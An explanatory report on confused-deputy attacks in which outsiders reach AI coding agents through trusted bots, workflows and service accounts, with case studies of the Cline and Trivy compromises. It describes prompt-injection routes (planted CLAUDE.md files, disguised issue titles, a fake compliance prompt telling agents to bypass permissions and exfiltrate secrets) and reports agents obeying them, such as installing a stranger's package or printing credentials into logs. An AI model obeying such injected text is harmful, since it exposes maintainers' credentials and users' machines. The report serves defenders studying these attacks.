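# Confused-deputy attacks on AI agents through trusted bots and service accounts

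## How bots come to give instructions to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as run commands, edit files and post comments. People start many agents by typing a request, but other software can start them too. For example, an agent may review a change proposed by a program that keeps a project's dependencies up to date, or try to repair a build that failed overnight before anyone has seen the failure. The programs that start these agents act through automation identities, which are accounts that only software uses, such as bots, installed apps and service accounts. A confused-deputy attack exploits the trust that teams place in those accounts. An outsider who is not allowed to instruct the agent takes over, manipulates or impersonates a bot that is allowed to, and the agent then uses its own powers on the outsider's behalf.

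Most documented cases come from the code-hosting site GitHub and its automation service, GitHub Actions. A repository is a project's store of files. An issue is a discussion thread for a bug report or suggestion, and anyone can open one on a public repository. A fork is a personal copy of someone else's repository, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes from a fork or from a branch of the same repository. A workflow is an automated process defined in a repository file. It consists of jobs, and GitHub runs each job on a runner, a server that carries out the job's steps. A secret is a stored credential, such as a cloud password, that a workflow can use without the value appearing in the file. An action is a reusable component that a workflow calls as one of its steps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action that runs their coding agent (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI,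 respectively). Anthropic's action responds when someone mentions @claude in a comment, and it can also run a fixed prompt on any GitHub event without a mention.

### Why teams let bots start agents

Dependency updates are the clearest example. Bots such as Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot open pull requests that move a project to newer versions of the packages it relies on. Sometimes a new version breaks the build, and somebody has to read the logs and change the code. In September 2025 Elastic, a search-software company, described giving that job to Claude Code. When a Renovate update fails to build, the agent reads the logs and commits a fix once it has verified one, which restarts the pipeline. Elastic lets the agent commit only to branches in Elastic's own repository. If the failing branch is in another repository, the fix goes into a new branch in Elastic's.

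Other kinds of failed builds can be handled the same way. According to a customer story from Anthropic, software starts more than four in five agent tasks at CircleCI, a build automation company, at the point of failure. Security alerts are a halfway case, because a person starts the agent but the material comes from a bot. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) describes a button that lets a person assign an alert to Copilot, Claude or Codex. The agent then analyses the advisory, opens a draft pull request and tries to fix any tests that the update breaks.

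For teams, the question of bot access often comes up as a nuisance. In March 2026, pull requests from an in-house bot at the software company Base44 kept failing their checks because the bot was not on the Claude workflows' list of those allowed to start them. Base44's *fix* (2026) added the bot to all three workflow files.

The potential reach is large. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a GitHub code search from September 2026 that returned roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to the Claude action, 2,200 to the Codex action and 1,600 to the Gemini action. An earlier count by the cloud-security company Wiz, in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, found the Claude action in over 12,000 public workflows and the Gemini action in over 1,000. The two counts may have used different methods, so they indicate growth only roughly, and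 neither shows how many of these workflows allow bots.

GitLab and Hugging Face also run agents on incoming contributions. In chat systems, a monitoring tool posts an alert in a channel, and in ticketing systems, an intake account turns a customer's email into a ticket. An agent that watches the channel or queue then starts work on the text.

### One run, from event to action

A repository's maintainers might want an agent to review every dependency update. The run begins when Dependabot pushes a branch with the new version number and opens a pull request. GitHub then emits an event, a structured record of what happened. The record contains the pull request's text (title, description, branch name) and the event actor, the account that GitHub names as the cause of the event. When that account is an automation identity, the event is a bot event. Sonar, which makes code-analysis tools, warns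 that the actor is whoever triggered the event and may differ from the author of the commit or pull request. The originator, the party whose content or intent started the process, may differ from both the actor and the author.

GitHub starts a workflow whenever one of the events listed in its file occurs. According to Wiz, anyone can trigger a run by opening an issue, commenting, joining a discussion or sending a pull request from a fork. GitHub withholds secrets from runs started by an ordinary `pull_request` event from a fork, but not from runs started by issue, comment or discussion events, or by `pull_request_target`, a variant that many teams use because their workflow needs a secret.

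A trigger check may first decide whether the event is allowed to start the agent. Maintainers can write the check into the workflow as a condition, or the action can supply one, though few actions do. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,033 actions from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace and from keyword searches, and found explicit controls on the caller's identity in 21. About 300 of the actions used no language model, so the share among the rest is a little higher. Among the ten actions that other projects reuse most, only the Claude and Codex actions had such controls. Both require the caller to have write access to the repository unless a setting relaxes the rule for particular users or bots. In the run described here, the maintainers have listed Dependabot in that setting,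 so the check passes.

Wang and colleagues also ran an automated analyser over 13,392 workflows that use these actions and confirmed that an outsider with no special access could exploit 496 of them. Their method does not count a workflow as exploitable if an effective check keeps the outsider's own account from reaching the agent. An attacker could still reach the agent through a trusted bot whose account passes the check, so the figure of 496 leaves out much of the exposure that comes through bots.

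The workflow next assembles the prompt. Maintainers write the fixed part in advance, and GitHub fills its placeholders with text from the event. Wang and colleagues analyze an issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository. Its prompt combines the instruction to choose labels with the issue's title and body, which were written by the person who opened the issue. Once running, an agent may also read repository files, comments, logs and earlier changes. The trigger check examined an account, but no step establishes that this account wrote the text in the prompt or meant it as a request.

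The agent can then use the job's copy of the repository, its GitHub token, and any secrets the workflow supplies. What it can do with them depends on the action. Wiz lists the Claude action as able to write files and push commits by default, while the Codex action works inside a sandbox and GitHub's own `ai-inference` action can do neither. Even an agent with few tools can have effects through its answer. In the labelling workflow, a second job adds the labels Codex returns to the issue, so text that influences Codex's answer also influences the second job, even though that job runs no model.

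GitHub treats a run that Dependabot starts through the usual push and pull-request events like one from a fork, according to its *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows*. The run gets a read-only token and no secrets except those that maintainers have stored specifically for Dependabot. GitHub checks the event actor to decide whether these limits apply. An agent under them can read the update but cannot use the token to post a review or push a fix. For workflows that fail as a result, GitHub says maintainers can stop Dependabot from starting the workflow, move the work into a two-step process that includes `pull_request_target`, or supply the missing secrets and raise the token's permissions. Only the second and third options let the agent do its job, so a team with a useful Dependabot reviewer has usually lifted GitHub's default limits.

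### Four kinds of automation identity

A GitHub App is an integration with its own bot account. Any personal account or organisation can register up to 100 apps. The registrant chooses the permissions the app will request and a name, which must be unique across GitHub. The app gets no special permissions on anyone else's repository until an organisation owner or repository administrator installs it. The app's operator holds a private key, which the app uses to sign requests for installation tokens. Each token lasts an hour and works only for the repositories and permissions of that installation. The bot has no password, so nobody can log in as it, but anyone who obtains the private key can keep requesting new tokens.

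The built-in workflow token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, is also an installation token. It belongs to an app that GitHub installs when a maintainer turns on Actions. GitHub automatically issues a new token for each job and limits it to the workflow's repository. The token expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's runners and 24 hours on a team's own. To prevent accidental loops, GitHub does not let events that a workflow causes with this token start further workflows, except for two event types meant for requesting a run. A team that wants one workflow's push or comment to start an agent in another therefore needs a different credential, which gives it a reason to create an app or a separate account.

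That separate account is often an ordinary user account controlled by a script, which GitHub calls a machine user. Anyone who can sign up can create one. It has a username and a password that the team must protect, and it uses a paid seat on an enterprise plan. The script holds a personal access token or a similar credential. Microsoft's *Identify supported Access Tokens* describes a "device token" as the equivalent for machine accounts. OAuth tokens, one common kind, stay active until someone revokes them, whereas an app's installation token expires within an hour. GitHub treats the account as an ordinary user, so a check that looks for app bots will miss it.

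Cloud service accounts are created outside GitHub, by administrators at companies that rent servers from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, so that software can use storage, machines or hosted models. They seldom cause the GitHub events that start workflows, but they matter because workflows log in with them. Wiz found that the standard login actions leave a service account's credentials on the runner as ordinary files, which an agent with file access can read, and that models protect these files less carefully than more familiar kinds of secrets. Wiz tested this on a workflow in which Gemini sorted incoming issues and a Google service account paid for the model. The researchers submitted an issue that posed as a request for a changelog inventory and told Gemini to open a new issue. Gemini declined to open one, but it printed the inventory, including the credentials, in the workflow's log.

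### Prompt injection

The false changelog request is an example of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

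Databases once had a problem that looks similar, in which visitors could enter commands through a web form. Engineers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database cannot interpret the data as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next from the whole. Developers can mark the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for suspicious phrases. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. David C thinks that a complete fix may never come. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves the matter more open, listing the separation of instructions from data as a research problem "if attainable". It also notes that emails, calendar events and webpages can all carry planted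 instructions.

Prompt injection has become much harder. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed, pre-written attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and that attacks carried over from one public contest now succeed against several recent models less than 1% of the time. The paper's automated attacker, a group of agents that share notes as they search for wording that works, still succeeded, and it did better with more capable models.

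The route by which text reaches an agent also matters. Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks on live GitHub workflows, placing the same hostile instructions either in a pull request's description or in a configuration file such as `CLAUDE.md`. The agent's software loads this file as guidance from the project's owners, even when an outsider's pull request has just added it. At least one attack through the file succeeded against seven of the nine models tested. In ten of fourteen comparisons across those seven models, the attack succeeded through the file but failed through the description. No attack succeeded by either route against two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but with only five runs per attack, the true success rate could still be fairly high. The two file attacks that the team repeated with Claude on GitLab and Hugging Face succeeded in every run.

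David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting what it can do when it is confused. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. The rule is easy to apply to a stranger's email but harder to apply to a bot event, because the event actor is the bot and the text may have come from anyone.

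## What a confused deputy is, and what changes when it is an AI agent

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to send debugging output there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

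Every permission check passed. The user had permission to run the compiler and to choose an output file, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. When the compiler tried to open the billing file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission and opened the file. The user had no right to change the billing file, but no check tested for that because the request came from the compiler.

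Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong, without being changed, when the staff added the licence. Making the compiler refuse every file in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to the directory, while refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protecting.

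### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler used what security researchers call ambient authority. A program with ambient authority only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the operation based on the program's identity or role. The name itself grants no permission, so anyone can supply it.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it a different one for the debugging output. A user who cannot write to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass, and so could not make the compiler write debugging output there. Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on capabilities and found that its capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on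 access lists.

*The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, changes the story so that the compiler itself updates the billing file to record how much computing time each user consumed. Staff could not fix that compiler by removing its access to the file, because billing would stop. Bots and agents also often need dangerous permissions for their ordinary work.

### Formal definitions

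Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, writes a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), meaning an operation on a resource, and writes Priv(*p*) for the set of privileges that a party *p* holds. A confused deputy occurs when a user *U* and a deputy *D* meet four conditions:

1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
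4. As a consequence, *D* performs *o* on *r*.

Taken literally, these conditions cover too much. A payment gateway moves money through banking systems that its customers cannot operate themselves, but it isn't a confused deputy. Gallo therefore adds a test of whether the requester was entitled to *cause* the action, even if someone else has to perform it. The gateway's customer was entitled to cause the payment. The compiler's statistics are harmless for a different reason, because the compiler writes them for its own purposes to a file that the user did not choose. That leaves cases where the request determines the target and the requester had no right to bring about the result.

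*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the confused-deputy problem for AI agents as one in which a logged-in user who lacks permission to reach a resource asks an agent that has it. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them from a personnel database that the employee cannot open. The agent knows who is asking but wrongly uses its own permissions instead of the employee's.

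Gallo's follow-up, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), replaces the named user with a causal history. Each request starts with a set of privileges, C₀, that it may cause others to exercise. A deputy is confused when the request causes an effect outside C₀ that the deputy has independent authority to produce. Under this definition, the requester's name and the number of intermediaries don't matter.

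### What an agent adds to Hardy's problem

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists three differences from Hardy's case. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance. The authority it uses comes from a chain of people, operators, other agents and services. And the hostile request arrives inside a document, email or tool result, whereas Hardy's user typed a file name where the program expected one.

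Where the hostile request appears probably matters most for security. Hardy's user controlled one value, while a stranger whose text reaches an agent may influence which tool it calls and every value it passes to that tool.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited common software for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has (the "capability gates" of the title, which are not capabilities in Hardy's sense), but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its particular values, is authorised. In a demonstration with a mock shop, a scripted tool call to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account stood in for the output of a manipulated model. LangChain's standard code carried it out. As at Tymshare, the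 software checked that the program could use the tool, but not whether this use was legitimate.

Real models make such calls, at very different rates. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models attempted it in 19%.

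It is less clear how far Hardy's remedy applies to AI agents. The news site The Record, reporting on David C's post for Britain's NCSC, wrote that the traditional ways to fix a confused deputy do not apply to language models. Surapani and colleagues argue instead that under a strict capability design untrusted text has no route to unrelated authority, although they found no agent framework that applies the design from end to end. Both positions seem too strong. Two capabilities would have made Hardy's compiler safe because a programmer would have fixed in code which one to use for which output. An agent that holds one capability to a secret key and another to a public comment thread chooses how to use them based on what it reads, some of which may be hostile. Capabilities cannot make that choice safe, but they can still guarantee that an agent without a capability to the key never uses the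 key, whatever it reads.

### Two deputies in a row

When a bot can start an agent, there are two deputies. An outsider gets the bot to act, and the agent then acts because of the bot's standing. The bot may be a simple script with no model in it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure between two agents, in which one lacks a permission and asks another that has it. They think language models are especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

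The bot and the agent go wrong in different ways. The bot forwards a request without preserving its original source, so the bot appears to be the source. This matches the definition of a confused deputy in *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. The agent uses its own permissions for someone else, as the program does in Hardy's account.

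*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a kind of laundering that can occur in agents' stored memories. The content may pass through unchanged, but later components can no longer distinguish outside data from an authorised instruction, and the content is given more authority than its origin warrants. A ticket opened by a bot can have the same effect. If the bot discards the source of the content, it cannot be recovered by examining the ticket's wording.

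To see what the outsider gains, suppose a company has a bot that opens a ticket whenever the overnight tests fail. Only staff and bots on an allowlist can start the company's coding agent. The company adds this bot to the list so that repairs can begin before staff arrive. The agent has a deployment key, which it uses to try out repairs on a test server. Years earlier, someone had also set up the bot to open a ticket for each message sent through the company's public contact form. The ticket system emails replies to whoever sent the message.

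| Party | Its own permissions | What the outsider can cause through it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | (submit, contact form) | |
| Bot | (read, contact form), (read, test results), (open, ticket), (start, agent) | A ticket in the bot's name, which starts the agent |
| Agent | (read, ticket), (read, code), (read, deployment key), (push, code), (reply, ticket) | Disclosure of the deployment key, or a change to the code |

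The outsider sends a message that looks like a fault report and asks for a reply containing the deployment settings. The bot opens a ticket. The trigger check finds the bot on the allowlist and starts the agent. If the injection works, the agent reads the key and includes it in its reply, which the ticket system emails to the outsider. As the company intended, the form accepts messages from anyone, the ticket system accepts tickets from the bot, the allowlist admits the bot, and the agent has access to the key.

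The outsider started with one permission and has in effect acquired (start, agent) and (read, deployment key). The attack needed both deputies, because the bot cannot read the key and the agent does not respond to strangers. As with the compiler, the code that handles the contact form was harmless until the company gave the bot a new permission for an unrelated reason.

#### How the definitions handle the example

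The four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* hold at each link. The outsider lacks (start, agent), which the bot has, and the bot lacks (read, deployment key), which the agent has. The conditions fit the whole chain less well because the outsider never sent the agent a request. The later definition in *Beyond Proof of Possession* covers the whole chain in one step. A message from the contact form is allowed to cause the bot to open a ticket, but this one caused the agent to disclose a key.

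Siu and colleagues' definition requires an authenticated user, and the outsider has no account. If we count the bot as the user, the attack fits the definition, but the bot is then the party that asked for too much. Suppose the company also lets the bot read the deployment key because the overnight tests need it. The outsider still receives the key, but the attack no longer fits the definition, because the bot could have read the key itself.

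Siu and colleagues' separate definition of indirect prompt injection does cover this version, because an instruction from an unauthenticated source led to an action that did not serve the authorised task. But applying the definition requires a system to trace each input to its true source, which they present as an ideal that real systems may only approximate. A trigger check that reads the event actor, for example, identifies only the bot and not the source of the instruction.

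Gallo proves that if a check considers only the privilege in question and whether the actor holds it, it must give the same verdict to any two events that match on those points, however different their histories. The proof is simple because a decision cannot depend on information it doesn't use. In practice, a ticket about a failed test and a ticket from the contact form both reach the trigger check as the same bot opening a ticket, so the check must admit both or refuse both.

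Recovering the history is difficult too. Gallo proves that no request can cause effects beyond its original authority if the system checks every effect and attributes it to the request that caused it. That attribution can fail when a request leaves data in a queue or database for a later job to pick up, because the job may start a new history. Many bots work this way. If the bot in the example collects the day's messages at midnight, the ticket's recorded history may begin with the bot, and the ticket's text may be the only trace of the outsider. Reid and colleagues describe a related gap in which investigators cannot connect an action to the party responsible because several parties share one service account.

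### Attacks that look similar

Prompt injection is a way of influencing a model, while a confused deputy is a misuse of authority, and either can occur without the other. A hidden sentence on a web page can make a summarising model praise the page, which is prompt injection, but if the model has no tools or private data, it has no authority for an attacker to misuse. If an agent has standing instructions to merge whatever a certain bot proposes, an outsider who gets the bot to propose the wrong change can exploit the agent without any hostile text. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, which is reasonable when the agent has authority that the attacker lacks.

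In impersonation, the outsider either makes the trigger check attribute an event to the bot that the bot did not cause, or creates an account that passes for a bot. Better authentication can stop this, but it would not have helped in the example, because the bot really did open the ticket.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft and confused deputies as separate threats to systems of agents. A token thief steals a bot's credential and uses it from somewhere else, which gives the thief the bot's permissions directly, without a deputy. In a confused-deputy attack, the legitimate agent uses its own authority for a purpose its owners did not intend.

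Developers of tool servers, which connect agents to outside services, also use "confused deputy" for a flaw in OAuth. OAuth lets a user authorise one program to act on their account at another service without sharing a password. The flaw can arise when a tool server uses one fixed identity with the service for many client programs. A user approves that identity once, and the service stores the approval. An attacker then registers a malicious client with the tool server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the stored approval and skips the consent screen, and the tool server forwards the resulting authorisation to the attacker. The tool server is a confused deputy, but the attack happens during login and doesn't require a model to read anything. Developers can prevent it by asking for the user's consent separately for each client.

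### Why authenticating the bot does not authorise the instruction

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether to allow it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. An OAuth permission such as `email.send`, for example, does not record which task the email is for or who may receive it. For bots, the argument can be set out as follows:

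1. Authenticating a bot event establishes which account caused the event.
2. The account that caused an event may not be the originator of the instructions it carries.
3. An instruction is authorised only if its originator is entitled to cause the action.
4. Therefore, authenticating the bot does not establish that the instruction is authorised.

The contact-form ticket is an example of premise 2. A critic would dispute premise 3, arguing that an agent's owners have the right to decide who may instruct it and that an allowlist records their decision, so by listing a bot they authorise whatever it sends.

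The owners do have that right, but an allowlist entry does not show how much they meant to authorise. A team that lists Dependabot presumably wants the agent to review updates, but has not agreed to carry out requests that a package's author puts in the release notes. If the owners did mean to authorise everything the bot delivers, there is no confused deputy, because the outsider was entitled to cause the result. In the example, that would mean the company had offered its deployment key to anyone who can fill in a contact form, which few owners would knowingly do. The objection therefore works only for bots whose inputs all come from parties the owners would trust to instruct the agent directly.

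*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) similarly proposes that a trusted tool's output should count as tainted if its inputs were untrusted, so that an attacker gains nothing when the tool repeats their text. The full scheme, which includes other rules, met its security condition in all 3,270 reachable states of a formal model. To apply this rule to a bot, the system would need a record of what went into the bot's message. Reid and colleagues advise against treating upstream output as proof of authorisation at all, and recommend checking each privileged action against current authority.

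Another objection is that the argument misdescribes attacks through stolen accounts, which are impersonation. If someone steals the bot's credentials and uses them to instruct the agent, the agent is obeying an impostor, and on this view calling it a confused deputy adds nothing.

This is correct for anything the bot could do by itself. A thief with the bot's token can open tickets without a deputy. But the thief can't use the token to read the deployment key, because the bot has no access to it. The thief has to open a ticket in the bot's name to get the agent to read the key. Gallo's original four conditions hold even if the thief counts as having all the bot's permissions. Siu and colleagues' definition also fits well, since an authenticated account is requesting something beyond its own permissions.

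Which of the two descriptions fits depends on whether the agent has permissions that the bot lacks. If it has none, the thief gains no new permission by going through the agent, and the case is ordinary credential theft. In the example, the agent's extra permissions include reading the deployment key and pushing code. Revoking the stolen token stops that thief, but the agent will still make those permissions available to the next person who gains control of the bot.

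## When the automation account itself is stolen

An attacker who has a bot's real credential does not need to fake the bot's identity. GitHub correctly reports that the bot's account caused the event, and a trigger check that allows the bot is working as designed. Two incidents from February 2026 show how attackers obtain and use such credentials. AI agents were involved in both, at different stages of the attack.

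### Why automation credentials attract thieves

Most automation credentials work for whoever presents them. A person who logs in may also need a code from a phone, but nobody can enter one when a script runs unattended, so teams give the script a token that works on its own. The script also has to keep running without anyone renewing its access, so teams are tempted to choose tokens that last for months or never expire.

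These tokens also tend to accumulate permissions and be used in more and more workflows. Aqua Security, which maintains the vulnerability scanner Trivy, had a service account called aqua-bot. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* infers from the thief's later actions that aqua-bot's personal access token could write to repositories across the organisation, and counts at least 33 workflows that used it. A flaw in any one of those workflows could expose every repository the token could write to. Replacing a token shared by so many workflows is also awkward, because any workflow that isn't updated stops working.

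Few people watch what a bot does from day to day. Bots act at all hours and repeat the same actions, so a little extra activity is easy to overlook. After an attacker stole aqua-bot's token, the account's normal release work continued for weeks while the attacker prepared a second attack.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool available as an editor extension and a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Cline's own report, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands.

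*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how the workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. On a copy of the repository, Khan tested a title disguised as an error message. Each time, Claude installed a package that Khan controlled and that could run its own code during installation.

The triage job had little worth stealing. Its GitHub token could read code and edit issues, and its only other secret was a key for Anthropic's models. But workflows in a repository can share a cache, which stores downloaded files so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. Code in the triage job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the legitimate files, then replace them with altered ones. Cline's nightly release workflow loaded files from the same cache and held the tokens for publishing Cline.

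Those tokens were meant for test builds, but they could also publish the real product. Cline used two extension marketplaces, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, and both tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline published test and production versions under the same package name.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token.

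On 17 February, at 11:26 UTC, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Likhith (2026), of the build-security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. Rizwan considers OpenClaw harmless, but BeyondMachines calls the installation a backdoor because OpenClaw runs a server on the user's machine as a background service.

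The thief probably came in through the triage agent, but neither Khan nor Rizwan proves it. Khan found failed nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of a tampered cache, and calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign and Trivy

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the workflows of well-known projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Hackerbot-Claw*, a Pillar Security report (Cohen, 2026), concludes that a person chose the targets and made the strategic decisions, while a language model wrote and submitted the attacks.

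Published counts of the victims differ. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), also from StepSecurity, gives three figures for successful attacks: at least four of seven targets in the introduction, at least six a little later, and five of seven in the summary. Cohen counts six targets and confirms code execution in three: Trivy, awesome-go (a software list) and Akri (a cloud-computing project). Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* lists eight targeted repositories but doesn't specify how many were successfully attacked. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count nine repositories that the account touched in any way.

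Much of the disagreement is about how much proof to require. Sharma's five cases include Microsoft and Datadog repositories, partly because steps in their logs took minutes longer than they should have. Hamsen and colleagues later confirmed that the attacker's command had run at Datadog, where it pushed a harmless branch. Adding Datadog to Cohen's three gives four confirmed cases, and Microsoft is a likely fifth.

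Trivy suffered the most damage. One of its workflows used `pull_request_target` and had access to aqua-bot's token. The maintainers noted in the file that code from pull requests never ran, but the workflow called a component from the pull request's copy of the repository. Snyk dates the flaw to October 2025, and Boost Security's scanner flagged it that November.

According to Sharma's timeline, the attacker's code ran in this workflow on 28 February at 03:28 UTC. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the stolen token to push a commit directly to the repository. Boost Security thinks the attacker probably first obtained the token a day earlier using a different account, which Trivy's maintainers attribute to the same attacker.

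The thief made the repository private, put an empty one in its place and deleted 97 releases. According to Cohen, aqua-bot's token also gave access to Aqua's publishing tokens, which the thief used to put an altered Trivy extension on OpenVSX. Whenever a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five AI coding agents (Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro) in the background, with settings meant to bypass their permission requests.

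In version 1.8.12, the extension gave the agents a prompt of about 2,000 words that posed as a compliance investigation. It told the agents to collect passwords and keys and send them out through every channel they could find. In version 1.8.13, a shorter prompt told them to publish the material in a new repository on the developer's own GitHub account. Cohen found no such public repositories, so it is unclear whether any agent obeyed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), a copy of the official vulnerability entry, names only version 1.8.12, while OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) describes malicious behaviour in both versions.

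Aqua disclosed the attack on 1 March and replaced credentials but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March an attacker used aqua-bot to release a version of Trivy that stole credentials from the machines it ran on. The attacker also redirected nearly all the version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code, so projects that already used the action ran that code without changing anything.

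Aqua says it contained this attack at about 20:38 UTC. A public timeline, *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), shows aqua-bot adding credential-stealing workflows to three Aqua repositories almost an hour later. On 22 March the attacker regained access and published two more malicious versions.

### Which steps involved a confused deputy

| Incident | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | An issue leads the triage agent to install and run a stranger's package | Confused deputy (the likely route) |
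| Cline | Altered cache files run inside the release workflow | Neither: code injection |
| Cline | The attacker copies the publishing tokens | Theft |
| Cline | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with the npm token | Use of a stolen credential |
| Trivy | Code from a pull request runs in a privileged workflow | Neither: code injection |
| Trivy | The attacker copies aqua-bot's token | Theft |
| Trivy | The thief deletes releases and publishes the altered extension | Use of stolen credentials |
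| Trivy | The extension instructs AI agents on developers' machines | Confused deputy, if an agent obeyed |

Hardy's compiler ran only its own code, but the workflows at Cline and Trivy ran code that the attacker had written, and that code used the workflows' authority directly. A looser definition would still count these code injections as confused deputies, since both workflows had authority that the attacker lacked.

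The Trivy extension is a borderline case. The attacker had no access to a developer's files and the agents did, so an agent that obeyed would meet Gallo's four conditions. But Khan points out that editor extensions run with the user's full permissions, so this one could have read the same files itself. Using the agents gave the attacker few new permissions, if any. It did save the attacker writing code to search an unfamiliar machine, and the uploads that version 1.8.13 requested would have looked like the developer's normal GitHub traffic.

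### Has a stolen bot given orders to an agent?

Neither incident shows the complete attack, in which a thief uses a stolen bot account to start an agent that accepts instructions from that bot. At Cline, the attacker probably got in through the agent and committed the theft afterwards. The Trivy theft came first, but the agents on developers' machines took their prompt from a local program, so they did not need to check for aqua-bot. Aqua-bot could push code and open pull requests in several Aqua repositories, so the thief could have started any agent there that accepted its events, but the published accounts do not mention one.

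These two cases cannot show how common the complete attack is. Neither can the workflow survey by Wang and colleagues, whose threat model assumes that attackers have not compromised maintainers' accounts. Victims might also overlook such an attack, since the log would show an approved bot starting an agent, which happens every day.

The hackerbot-claw account tried to instruct agents under its own name and failed. It submitted two pull requests to the ambient-code project that replaced the `CLAUDE.md` file with hostile instructions, and it planted instructions in two issues at Datadog. Claude recognised and refused all four attempts. Sharma notes that the agent at ambient-code could not have changed any files even if it had followed the instructions, because its tools only let it read and comment. It could still have posted the false approval the attacker wanted.

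A stolen bot account would have helped the attacker little at either project, because both workflows already let strangers trigger them. It is more useful where a trigger check blocks strangers. Maintainers who rely on such a check probably give the agent more powerful tools, so an attack that gets past it could do more damage.

### Detecting misuse of a genuine account

A stolen account is genuine, so defenders can't detect the attack from its name and have to look at what the account does. At Trivy, an early sign came on 28 February, when aqua-bot created branches named with a robot and a lobster emoji, the same name that hackerbot-claw used in its own pull requests.

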